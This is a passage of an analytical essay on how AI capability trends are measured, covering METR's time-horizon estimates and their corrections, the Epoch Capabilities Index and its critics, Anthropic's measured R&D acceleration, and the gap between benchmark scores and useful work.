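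Without the two versions of GPT-4, the slope for the remaining five models is about 1.03. This suggests that most of the stretching occurred between the models of 2023 and those of 2025, and that within 2025 the new suite mainly shifted horizons upward. Five models over such a narrow range can't establish this firmly, but it is a reason not to apply the factor of 1.206 everywhere. The correction from 7 months to 5.8 suits a trend that starts with GPT-4, but using it for growth among the newest models could adjust for a distortion that isn't there.

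### The March 2026 correction

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The fit had included a penalty on steep slopes, a form of regularisation, which statisticians use to keep a model from fitting noise. The penalty made every curve a little too shallow. According to METR, removing it lowered the 50 percent horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent and had less effect on earlier ones.

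A simplified case shows why the mistake lengthened the horizons of strong models. Suppose an agent passes 90 percent of one-hour tasks. With a slope of 1, the curve reaches 50 percent at 9 hours. With a slope of 0.9, success declines more slowly and the curve reaches 50 percent at 11.5 hours. For an agent that passes only 10 percent of one-hour tasks, the same change shortens the horizon from 6.7 minutes to 5.2. The penalty therefore made the trend somewhat too steep. It probably changed the doubling time by only a few percent, since a 20 percent reduction in the horizon is about a third of a doubling and the horizon had doubled about eight times since early 2023.

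In the same review, METR examined other choices it could reasonably have made. It focused on Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon at the time, at 11 hours and 59 minutes.

| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Fit other curve shapes | Up to 35% lower for recent models | Up to 100% higher |
| Use only private tasks | 40% lower for Opus 4.6, similar for most others | Usually lower for recent models |
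| Correct for random errors in task lengths | Perhaps 30% lower for the strongest models (0 to 60%) | Perhaps 20% higher (0 to 50%) |
| Count no task as longer than 8 hours | 10 to 15% lower for recent models | Little change |

The logistic curve is especially sensitive to failures on easy tasks. It predicts near-certain success on the shortest tasks, so when an agent occasionally fails them, the fit flattens the whole curve. METR tried replacing every result of Opus 4.6 on tasks under 15 minutes with a success. Although the altered results were strictly better, the 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80 percent horizon almost doubled, to more than 2 hours.

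The drop on private tasks comes almost entirely from leaving out RE-Bench, whose five tasks are all public. Opus 4.6 did far better on them than Opus 4.5 had. METR considers the scores legitimate because Anthropic told it that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and because Opus 4.6 is generally strong at optimisation problems. Five tasks of a type that suits Opus 4.6 therefore added nearly five hours to its horizon.

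METR defends its estimates by arguing that reasonable alternative methods mostly give results within the published intervals. It considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve, often a factor of two in each direction. This is a fair defence of the intervals, but most of the alternatives lower the 50 percent horizon for recent models, so the published figures for those models are probably biased upward.

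### The 16-hour ceiling

By early 2026 the suite had too few hard tasks left. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gave the 95 percent interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon as 5.3 to 66 hours and warned against taking the estimate of about 12 hours literally. The interval spans 3.6 doublings, or almost 16 months of progress at TH1.1's rate since 2023.

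On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. The same day, it posted a notice on the dashboard that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Only five of the 228 tasks are that long, and none exceeds 30 hours.

Estimating a 50 percent time horizon requires tasks both shorter and longer than the horizon, including some that the agent usually fails. If there are only five longer tasks and the agent goes from always failing one of them to always passing it, its success rate on those tasks rises by 20 percentage points. If the slope is 1 and nothing else constrains the curve, a rise from 40 to 60 percent more than doubles the horizon.

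Benchmarks that reach 100 percent have the same problem, but saturation is harder to recognise in a time horizon. Benchmark scores visibly level off, whereas the logistic curve always gives a number of hours, even when little evidence supports it. A forecaster who treats a figure such as "16 hours or more" as exactly 16 hours may understate growth, while one who leaves it out loses the data point for the strongest model.

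### The November 2026 suite

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented METR's next version, TH2, on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, the update adds tasks estimated to take humans much longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended tasks, some of which require judgment.

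*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this time horizon keeps doubling about every 3.6 months. It cites The Information for its main results.

Both news reports give the doubling time in METR's original plot as about four months, but the original result was seven. Four months is close to TH1.1's figure for the period since 2023 (131 days, or 4.3 months), so people apparently now remember the figure from the later suite and shorter period as the original. The 18-month version of Moore's law came to be attributed to Moore's 1965 paper in much the same way.

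For models since 2024, TH1.0 gave a doubling time of 3.6 months and TH1.1 gave 2.9. The November result of 3.6 months would therefore be no change if compared with TH1.0's figure, a slowdown if compared with TH1.1's, and a large acceleration if compared with the original seven months. A fair comparison has to use the same period and, as far as possible, the same models.

A forecast that uses both TH1.1 and TH2 needs a way to convert between their scales. If TH2 stretches the scale as much as TH1.1 did, with a slope of 1.2, the 4.3-month doubling time on TH1.1 would appear as 3.6 months on TH2 for the same models. If the slope is below 1, progress will look slower on TH2 than on TH1.1. Going from Opus 4.6's 12 hours to a 40-hour work week takes 1.7 doublings, or about six months at the new rate, but that estimate needs the same caution because the 12-hour figure comes from TH1.1 and the 40-hour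 figure from TH2.

Linking TH1.1 to TH2 is hard because the two suites work best on models of different strength. A strong model passes nearly everything on TH1.1, so its horizon there is uncertain, and a weak one may fail nearly all the long tasks that TH2 adds. Analysts may therefore struggle to find the roughly 31 shared models that Costa's estimate requires.

Long tasks are also difficult to time. Measuring a week-long task means paying a professional for a week per attempt, and some attempts fail. Estimates are cheaper but somewhat less accurate. In its review of the TH1.1 data, METR found that 80 percent of single human attempts were within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80 percent of estimates were within a factor of four. Random errors of this size also make the strongest models' horizons too long, because the tasks with the longest recorded times tend to be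 those whose times METR overestimated.

### Errors in the human times

METR's standard fit treats each task's length as exactly known. ErnestScribbler (2026) dropped that assumption in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a LessWrong post from 29 November 2026, and carried the uncertainty in human completion times through to the horizons and doubling times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variant, but the horizons were much less stable.

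Including the uncertainty widened the horizons' intervals by 14 percent. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. METR averages only the times of people who finished a task, so the recorded length is too short for a typical person. Most of METR's own alternatives lower the horizons, and this correction may cancel much of their effect.

The largest effect came from a systematic error. If the people METR hired were all faster or slower than the intended expert by the typical difference between individuals, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3. A 40-hour horizon could actually be 17 or 92 hours.

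Overstating every task time by the same factor does not change the doubling time. If every recorded time is m times too long, every horizon is also m times too long, so the ratio between any two models' horizons and the slope of the line stay the same. The error does shift the forecast date on which AI reaches a given horizon. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or a bit more than four months at the November rate.

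An error that grows with task length is more serious. In logarithms, suppose the recorded and true lengths are related by

$$\ln t_{\text{recorded}} = a + c \ln t_{\text{true}}.$$

The constant a moves all horizons together, but c multiplies the growth rate, as Costa's slope does. ErnestScribbler identified one bias that could affect c, but he could not test it. METR may have given harder tasks to stronger people, who would have finished them faster than the people who timed the easy tasks would have. The long tasks would then look shorter than they are, c would be below 1, and the horizon would be growing faster than the chart shows.

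For instance, suppose the people timed on eight-hour tasks were twice as fast as those timed on eight-minute tasks, with speed rising steadily in between. The range from 8 minutes to 8 hours covers 5.9 doublings in the recorded times, but it would cover 6.9 if everyone had been equally skilled. A measured doubling time of seven months would then correspond to a true doubling time of six months. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check this.

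## Whether equal steps on a capability scale are equal gains

METR's tasks share a unit, the hour of human work, though those hours are hard to measure. Most benchmarks have no common unit, so combining them into a single long trend requires building a scale first. The best-known attempt is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. A forecaster who says that progress on this scale has doubled in speed assumes that a one-point increase is as large a gain near the top as near the bottom.

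### How the index works

Ho and colleagues based the index on item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate the ability of test takers and the difficulty of test items together. Their formula for the score of model m on benchmark b is

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's discrimination, or how sharply scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent. If the discrimination is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty should score 73 percent, and a model two units above it should score 88 percent. If the discrimination is 2, a model only one unit above the difficulty should score 88 percent.

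Few models have been tested on every benchmark. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Models with scores on two benchmarks make it possible to place both on the same scale. Suppose an old benchmark has a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1, and models P and Q score 73 and 88 percent on it, so their abilities are 1 and 2. If P scores 12 percent and Q scores 50 percent on a new benchmark, the formula gives that benchmark a difficulty of 2 and a discrimination of 2. A newer model, R, tested only on the new benchmark, scores 88 percent, so its ability is 3.

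If P had scored 27 percent on the new benchmark instead of 12, the discrimination would be 1 and R's ability would be 4. This change in one low score by an older model would double R's lead over Q. The real calculation is less sensitive to a single score because it fits all the abilities, difficulties and discriminations together to the whole set of scores. But estimates for the newest benchmarks have the same weakness, because most models still score near the bottom on them. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of these benchmarks.

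The benchmark scores don't determine the scale's zero or the size of its units. The predicted scores stay the same if you add 5 to every ability and difficulty, or if you double them all and halve the discriminations. Ho and colleagues therefore gave one benchmark, the common-sense test WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1. For the published index, Epoch AI instead set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The two are 0.84 units apart on the original scale, so one original unit is about 24 index points. Since the zero is arbitrary, it makes no sense to say that GPT-5 is 15 percent better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

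Within the model, a difference in scores corresponds to a change in the odds of a correct answer. A 20-point lead multiplies those odds by about 2.3 on a benchmark with WinoGrande's discrimination, and by 5.4 on one that discriminates twice as sharply. The index treats each benchmark as a single item, however many questions it contains. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would therefore roughly double its weight.

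### The bend in 2024

The best available models gained about 0.55 units a year in Ho and colleagues' data, with a 95 percent interval of 0.45 to 0.67. A gain of 0.55 is about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Ability on this scale also predicts METR's time horizons fairly well, explaining 85 percent of the variation in their logarithms. By that relationship, a year of progress multiplies the horizon by 7.6, so it doubles about every four months.

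The trend isn't quite straight. Ho and colleagues fitted two lines and estimated from the data where they met. In April 2024, the slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, a factor of 1.95, close to the 90 percent acceleration that Epoch AI later announced. But Ho and colleagues recommend their method only for flagging cases that deserve a closer look. In simulated histories with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38 percent of the time on average.

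Epoch AI links the bend to reasoning models such as o1. OpenAI released the first of these models in September 2024. In Epoch AI's newer data, the top score has risen 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

The individual scores complicate this explanation. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, Claude 3 Opus 126.5 in February 2024 and GPT-4.5 137.6 in February 2025, and Epoch AI classifies all three as non-reasoning models. The best non-reasoning score barely moved for a year, then rose 11 points in the next. Something besides reasoning may have sped up progress, or the scale may have changed during 2024. GPT-4's score may also be too high, since its 90 percent interval runs from 121 to 130. There were few leading models before 2024, so the slope before the bend depends heavily on that score.

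### Lewis's objection

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI has no scale on which equal steps are equal gains, and that the 2024 bend may come from the measurements. He first points out that the size of a gain depends on the curve in the formula. On a logistic curve with a discrimination of 1, going from 50 to 73 percent is as large a gain in ability as going from 73 to 88. On a straight line, the first gain would be about one and a half times as large as the second. Ho and colleagues tried a straight line cut off at 0 and 100 percent, and it fitted the scores about as well as the logistic curve did, so the data can't show which steps are equal.

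Lewis considers this a minor problem for the overall picture. Models' scores and ranks correlate at about 0.97, so the chart looks similar with either. But he warns against using rank to measure the speed of progress, because a company could create an apparent burst by releasing a hundred small upgrades instead of one large one.

Lewis is more concerned that benchmarks change along with the models, because designers aim for the range where current and near-future models differ. If AI progress slowed while each new benchmark covered a narrower range of ability, scores would still climb quickly. The formula can separate the two effects only if every benchmark's curve has the same shape, apart from being shifted or stretched, and he doubts that real benchmarks meet this condition.

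He found that benchmarks released from 2024 on have about 1.5 times the average discrimination of earlier ones. The ratio rises to about 2 without the mild penalty that Epoch AI uses to keep its estimates from becoming extreme.

Higher discrimination doesn't inflate the index by itself, because the formula allows for it. In the example above, R's lead was smaller when the new benchmark had higher discrimination. Lewis's suspicion is about what the new benchmarks test. From 2024, many of them covered mathematics, coding and multi-step problems, where reasoning models are strong. The single "ability" behind the index would then have tilted toward those skills. This would appear partly as higher ability for the new models and partly as higher discrimination for the new tests. Progress would then seem to speed up even if models had improved steadily across a fixed mix of skills.

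The sharper discrimination fits this account, but Lewis concedes that it fits others too. The formula may have handled sharper tests correctly, in which case the acceleration is real. Or older benchmarks may have low estimated discriminations because most of the models in the data are recent and score near the maximum on them. He also chose 2024 as the dividing line somewhat arbitrarily, and he did not recalculate the index using only earlier or only later benchmarks. The turn toward reasoning tests could plausibly have created or enlarged the bend, but Lewis does not estimate how much of the bend it explains.

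### Where short tasks meet long ones

METR's time horizons also grew faster from 2024, and Lewis thinks the cause may lie within METR's task set. A changing mix of benchmarks can't explain the faster growth, since METR gives the models a common set of tasks. Roughly the easiest quarter of the tasks are the very short ones from SWAA, and most of the rest come from HCAST. Lewis observes that scores started to rise faster at about 25 percent, where models had mastered the short tasks and moved on to the long ones.

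Long tasks should distinguish more sharply between models of similar ability. If a task consists of n steps and a model completes each one with probability q, its chance of finishing the task is qⁿ. When q rises from 90 to 95 percent, success on a one-step task rises by 5 points, but success on a ten-step task rises from 35 to 60 percent. In log-odds, which METR's curve uses, the gain on the ten-step task is about 1.4 times the gain on the one-step task. A model that improved at a constant rate would then appear to improve faster as it moved from short tasks to long ones.

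Lewis uses the same idea to explain why Claude Opus 4.6's 50 percent horizon fell when METR replaced the model's failures on short tasks with successes. A single curve has to average a shallow slope for short tasks with a steep one for long tasks, and the changed results let it fit the long tasks more closely. If he is right, the two measures agree about 2024 partly because reasoning models began to be tested on reasoning in both at that point on the scale.

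He also questions what a doubling of the horizon means. The logarithm of the horizon rises almost linearly with the share of METR's tasks that a model completes. Each gain of 6 percentage points roughly doubles the horizon, so a gain of 30 points makes it about 32 times as long. The same results can therefore be described as steady growth in the share of tasks completed or exponential growth in the horizon.

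This relationship is an empirical finding, because METR measured the human times separately. Lewis attributes it to how long people take on tasks. The time a person needs seems to grow exponentially as a task gets harder for them, and a less able person takes some multiple of a more able person's time. Studies of human response times generally find this pattern. The exponential would then partly reflect how human task times grow with difficulty.

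The gap between two models can look very different in minutes than in raw score. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 had 719. If capability were proportional to minutes, the step between them would be larger than all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic scale, it is 1.3 doublings, or about 8 points of raw score. Lewis finds the first description absurd, and few people would defend it, but he says the choice between minutes and their logarithm is partly a matter of taste. An employer who pays by the hour, for example, has a reason to prefer minutes.

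### What Epoch's evidence can exclude

The best evidence that the acceleration is real comes from Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published almost four months before Lewis's essay. It covers four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and WeirdML (a test of unusual machine-learning problems). For each measure, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data and checked how well they predicted later results, mainly over the following six months.

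Separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions on the first three measures. Reasoning models started higher and improved about two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the exact rate is uncertain. On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best.

More frequent releases are unlikely to explain the bend, because it remained when Epoch AI converted the data to daily values and interpolated between releases. The bend is also unlikely to come from fitting a flexible curve to data the analyst had already seen, because the test was to predict later results.

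But prediction can't show that the scale is even. All eight curves pass through the same scores, so a bent line would predict future scores better than a straight one whether progress really accelerated in 2024 or the scale stretched. The three measures also overlap in subject, consisting mostly of programming and mathematics. Computers can check the answers to these problems, so companies can train models on them directly. Epoch AI warns that progress on other tasks may not have sped up as much.

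Epoch AI and Lewis explain the WeirdML result differently. Epoch AI notes that models get only five attempts and no outside tools, a setting that recent training has not targeted, and that only about a year of the data predates reasoning models. Lewis cites the benchmark's low discrimination, which by his account should make the bend disappear. He also thinks the mathematics index, most of whose tests date from 2024 or later, bends less than the ECI, though he admits he may be seeing what he wants to see.

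A cleaner test would follow models from 2023 to 2026 on one kind of task with the same discrimination throughout. Such a test is hard to find because the weak models fail nearly every task that can distinguish between the strong ones. For now, there is good evidence that progress sped up on the mathematics and programming tasks that companies were training models on. It is much less certain that the rate of progress doubled, or that it rose for AI capability in general.

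### From 2 to 30 minutes

In October 2026 Nguyen and Fithian tested METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, using METR's results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks. In the simpler of their two models, the chance p that AI j completes a task of length t is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a_j - \beta\, f(\log_2 t).$$

Here a is the AI's ability, and f converts human time into difficulty. METR's method makes f a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian instead fitted a single curve for all the AIs, which can flatten or steepen but never fall. Their second model also gives each task its own difficulty, which may be higher or lower than expected from its length, and accounts for the tendency of repeated runs to agree. An AI's runs on a task all had the same result 83 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent if the runs had been independent.

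The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Tasks that take a person 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for an AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart.

To check whether the flat stretch was more than noise, Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly left out a fifth of the task families and predicted the results on them. Both of their models did better than the straight line on all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, such as those of the GPT-4 era, and some of these horizons moved outside METR's published 95 percent intervals. The results hardly changed for the strongest AIs.

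The flat stretch did not produce METR's 2024 acceleration, although the leading models passed through it around that time. On a flat stretch, a small gain in ability becomes a large gain in minutes, but METR's straight line leaves out the flat stretch, so its published horizons don't jump there. Nguyen and Fithian found that their plain ability scores, once converted to METR's units by choosing two constants, almost exactly match METR's published points (R² = 0.996). These converted scores match METR's points more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected horizons do.

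METR's chart therefore shows ability more reliably than it shows minutes. On its logarithmic axis, equal distances represent roughly equal gains in the log-odds of completing METR's tasks, but the labels in minutes are less reliable in the middle of the range. The growth is still exponential, which Nguyen and Fithian explicitly do not challenge.

Their result also leaves Lewis's concern about discrimination open. Both models use a single β for all tasks, so they assume that short and long tasks discriminate equally sharply once their difficulty is known. Moreover, a scale with equal steps in success on METR's tasks may not have equal steps in capability, a problem Lewis calls the right ruler for the wrong thing.

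Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why difficulty should keep rising in a straight line beyond METR's longest tasks. If one-day and one-week tasks were about equally hard for AI, the horizon could grow very quickly with little gain in ability. If difficulty instead rose more steeply with task length, the horizon would understate progress.

### Anthropic's index since October 2025

These questions became practical in November 2026 with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic tracks its models with its own version of the Epoch index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company and estimated that scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

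| Basis of the comparison | Speed since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Epoch AI's public scores, Claude models to June 2026 | 1.7 |
| Epoch AI's public scores, Claude models to July 2026 | 1.4 |

The last two rows are a rough check using only the first and last models of each period. The best Claude score on Epoch AI's index rose from 126.5 in February 2024 to 146.9 in September 2025, or 13 points a year. It then rose 22 points a year if the comparison ends with Claude Fable 5 in June, or 18 if it ends with Claude Opus 5 in July, which scored slightly lower. The recent scores are uncertain by about 3 points in each direction, but the public data at least show a change in the same direction as METR's.

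Lewis's explanation for the 2024 bend doesn't apply directly, because METR's baseline begins in March 2024, when the shift toward reasoning tests had already begun. Nguyen and Fithian's flat stretch doesn't apply either, because the index doesn't use human task times.

The problem of changing tests remains, and it may be worse here. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, reports that Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results connect these to Epoch AI's public data, so outsiders can't check whether Anthropic's newer tests separate models more sharply or cover different skills. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd discusses an earlier case where the two indexes differed on Claude Mythos. His best guess is that Anthropic's contains more coding and agent tasks, while Epoch AI's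 depends more on advanced mathematics. Ho and colleagues had already found that Claude models tend to do better on coding than their overall ability predicts, so a shift toward coding tests would raise their scores.

The measured acceleration also depends on which models are included. Globaia reports that METR's figure is higher than the one Anthropic published mainly because METR included newer, unreleased models. When METR included other developers' models, the acceleration fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others. Some of Anthropic's growth could also be catching up with other developers. In October 2025 the best Claude model was about 3 points behind the leader on Epoch AI's index, and by June 2026 a Claude model was the leader. Epoch AI still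 describes the best scores from all developers as a straight line since September 2024.

METR concludes overall that Anthropic's models are probably improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. METR relied on more than the index, so objections to the index don't refute this conclusion. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, a restriction that also applies to Epoch AI's findings about 2024.

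The size of the acceleration matters because Anthropic has made it part of its safety policy. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains that one threshold is crossed when progress reaches twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research, if AI is plausibly the cause. She thinks the company has already crossed it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that models from July had crossed the company's early warning threshold.

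A threshold defined as a ratio of speeds needs a scale on which every point represents the same gain in capability. If a point above Anthropic's October 2025 level represented only about half as much capability as a point below it, the measured 1.9-fold acceleration would be no acceleration. If it represented twice as much, progress would be almost four times as fast as before. The benchmark scores can't rule out either case, although neither is especially likely.

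Cotra also uses METR's finding to estimate how much AI speeds up Anthropic's researchers, which magnifies any error in the scale. She reasons that better algorithms are only one source of progress, so doubling the pace of overall progress requires algorithms to improve about 2 to 3 times as fast. Researchers' labour is also only one input to better algorithms. In her simple model, the speedup in labour is the square of the speedup in algorithms, or 4 to 9 times, and she raises this to about 10 because new ideas get harder to find. Her estimate agrees with the speedup of about 12 times that Anthropic's staff informally report. But if algorithms were improving only 1.5 times as fast, the labour speedup would be 2.25 times before the adjustment for harder ideas.

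## Whether higher scores still mean more useful work

Transistor counts kept doubling after 2004, but the speed of ordinary programs grew much more slowly. AI would show the same decoupling if scores and time horizons kept rising while the useful work AI systems do failed to keep up.

A gap between scores and usefulness distorts a forecast's growth rate only if the gap changes over time. Suppose agents' time horizons on METR's test tasks double every seven months, but the real tasks they can handle are only half as long. If the gap stays at a factor of two, the length of those real tasks also doubles every seven months, and every milestone arrives seven months late. A forecaster who has measured the gap once can correct for that delay. If the gap itself doubles every 14 months, the length of real tasks doubles only every 14 months, and the delay keeps growing.

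### Passing tests and satisfying maintainers

SWE-bench Verified counts a software fix as correct if it passes the project's tests, but maintainers, the programmers who decide what goes into an open-source project, require more than passing tests. The Decoder describes a study by METR researchers in which four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 changes written by AI agents. METR (2026) found that maintainers would have turned down roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. The agents dated from mid-2024 to the second half of 2025.

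Maintainers' decisions are noisy, so the researchers also had them judge changes written by humans and adjusted for the results. According to a summary on daily.dev, the share of changes that maintainers would accept was on average 24 percentage points below the automatic score. Some rejected changes had poor code quality, while others broke unrelated code or failed at their main purpose.

METR doesn't consider this a fundamental limit on the agents' abilities, because the agents had only one attempt, while a human developer would get comments from the maintainer and try again. A score can also miss good work, because some tests check for one particular change instead of accepting any valid solution, as OpenAI notes.

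It's harder to tell whether this gap is constant, because it can be measured as a ratio or as a difference in percentage points. Suppose an agent's score rises from 40 to 80 percent. The merge rate would rise from 20 to 40 percent if maintainers always accepted half of what passes, or from 16 to 56 percent if it always stayed 24 points below the score. The study found some sign that merge rates were improving more slowly than scores, though daily.dev describes this as a weaker finding. Merge rates would also rise more slowly in percentage points if maintainers always accepted half of what passes, with no decline in the quality of passing code.

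### Messier tasks and other kinds of work

METR's original time horizon paper listed five ways its tasks differ from real work. A computer can score every task, and none of the tasks involves other agents. Few require careful use of a limited resource, few penalize a single mistake, and the environment usually changes only when the agent changes it. METR broke these differences down into 16 "messiness factors" and gave a messiness score to every task that takes a person at least a minute.

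No model succeeded on more than 30 percent of the messier half. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that this should have been the main result of METR's paper, since the messier tasks better represent what software engineers do. That is a good argument about how capable the models were, but METR also found that success had risen at a similar rate on the messier and cleaner halves, which is consistent with a constant gap between them. That comparison covers only models up to early 2025, and even the messier half consists of tasks that a computer can score.

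Differences between fields are much larger. Thomas Kwa, one of the paper's main authors, reviewed them in a January 2026 note for METR. A follow-up study using the same method found that horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software, but horizons for computer tasks that require looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models perceived images poorly. Kwa estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. If horizons for visual computer tasks also doubled every seven months, the 40- to 100-fold gap would put them three to four years behind software.

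Human time also predicts success better for some kinds of work than for others. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance software jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's chance of completing it. Price should be a decent proxy for the hours an engineer needs, and Kwa says he still doesn't know why it didn't predict success. If length and difficulty are this weakly linked in paid work, a longer horizon on METR's tasks doesn't show which paid jobs an agent can now do.

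### Witkin's case against the METR graph

Witkin thinks METR's chart is almost no evidence of whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers, and that it "cannot be saved". His main objection is to METR's estimates of how long the tasks take humans. Of the 170 tasks in the first suite, 97 came from HCAST, which covers most task lengths between a minute and several hours. For these, METR had 286 successful attempts, about three per task, by engineers it had recruited mainly through its employees' professional networks. Witkin considers this sample far too small and biased to represent software engineers, let alone "humans".

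Witkin also objects to how the engineers were paid. They received $50 to $100 an hour, so they earned more by taking longer. METR added two bonuses to encourage speed. Anyone who succeeded got half the hourly rate multiplied by the average time on the task, and the fastest person got the full rate multiplied by that average. Witkin argues that most people couldn't expect to be the fastest and therefore still gained by going slowly.

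Taking longer raised an engineer's pay per task but lowered their pay per hour. For a task that takes people two hours on average, at $100 an hour, someone who finishes in two hours earns $200 plus a $100 bonus, or $150 an hour. Someone who takes three hours earns $300 plus the bonus, or about $133 an hour. An engineer with other work available therefore had a reason to hurry, even if they had no hope of finishing first.

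Witkin has better evidence that the human completion times are too long. When METR staff watched recordings of 50 attempts, they found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit. METR also found that the engineers who maintained its code solved problems from it 5 to 18 times faster than hired engineers did. Witkin writes that if a specialist could do a five-hour task in one hour, the five-hour figure misleads readers about how well AI can replace engineers.

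Many readers replied to Witkin that this kind of error shifts every horizon but doesn't change the doubling time. He answers that the error probably isn't uniform, because a specialist might finish long tasks in a fraction of the recorded time but couldn't finish very short ones much faster. Correcting the times would then shorten long horizons more than short ones, making the trend shallower.

METR's tasks span a factor of about 10,000 in length, or 13.3 doublings. If the longest tasks should be five times shorter and the shortest are right, with the error growing steadily in between, 11 doublings remain and a doubling time of seven months becomes 8.5 months. Growth would still be exponential and fast. Correcting for the time people spent reading instructions would have the opposite effect and make the trend steeper. If a ten-minute task is really five minutes of work, for example, the correction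 extends the short end of the scale.

Witkin's other objections have since been partly tested. About a third of HCAST tasks have public solutions, which models may have seen in training. Witkin could identify 35 of the 46 task families in METR's suite, and found that 11 had public solutions and another 10 had public tasks. When METR later used only private tasks, most models' horizons were similar, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40 percent. Witkin also pointed out that METR's error bars ignored the uncertainty in the human times, which he was confident was enormous. When ErnestScribbler included that uncertainty, the error bars on the horizons widened by 14 percent. That calculation accounts for random error but can't correct for a sample that is biased throughout.

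So Witkin is largely right about the level of the horizons, and his arguments are a good reason not to read "five hours" as five hours of an expert's work. They give much less reason to reject the doubling time over several years. The recent trend is easier to doubt because it depends on long tasks. Kwa mentions a warning from his colleague Tom Cunningham that most long tasks have only estimated times, so a systematic error in those estimates could distort the measured speed-up in 2025.

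### What the metric was meant to show

Kwa defines the horizon as the amount of human labour, done by one person in sequence, that an AI can replace with a 50 percent success rate, not the length of time an AI can work alone. He thinks the important results were the long-run slope, one doubling every six to seven months, and the extrapolation to a horizon of one working month in 2030. He considers the horizon of any particular model imprecise. METR estimated 4 hours and 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, and Kwa says he has no idea whether the true figure is 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

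He also warns against inferring usefulness directly from the horizon. Some work is worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98 percent of the time, because mistakes are costly and hard to detect. Doubling the horizon also doesn't double the degree of automation. An agent that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, so a person will need longer to fix each failure.

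Horizons of months or years are also hard to interpret, because every task in METR's suite is self-contained, while most projects that take people months involve working with others. A three-year horizon could mean that an AI can do a three-year project with regular feedback from a manager, or that it can do the project independently. Kwa says there is no right answer, since none of the tasks involves back-and-forth with a person.

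Kwa points out that any task a computer can grade can also be used for reinforcement learning, and AI companies do a lot of this training. To build an automatically graded test that doesn't exaggerate real performance, METR would have to make its tasks more realistic than the companies' own training tasks. If companies keep training mainly on tasks that computers can check, scores on such tasks could rise faster than performance on other work.

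### Developers with and without AI

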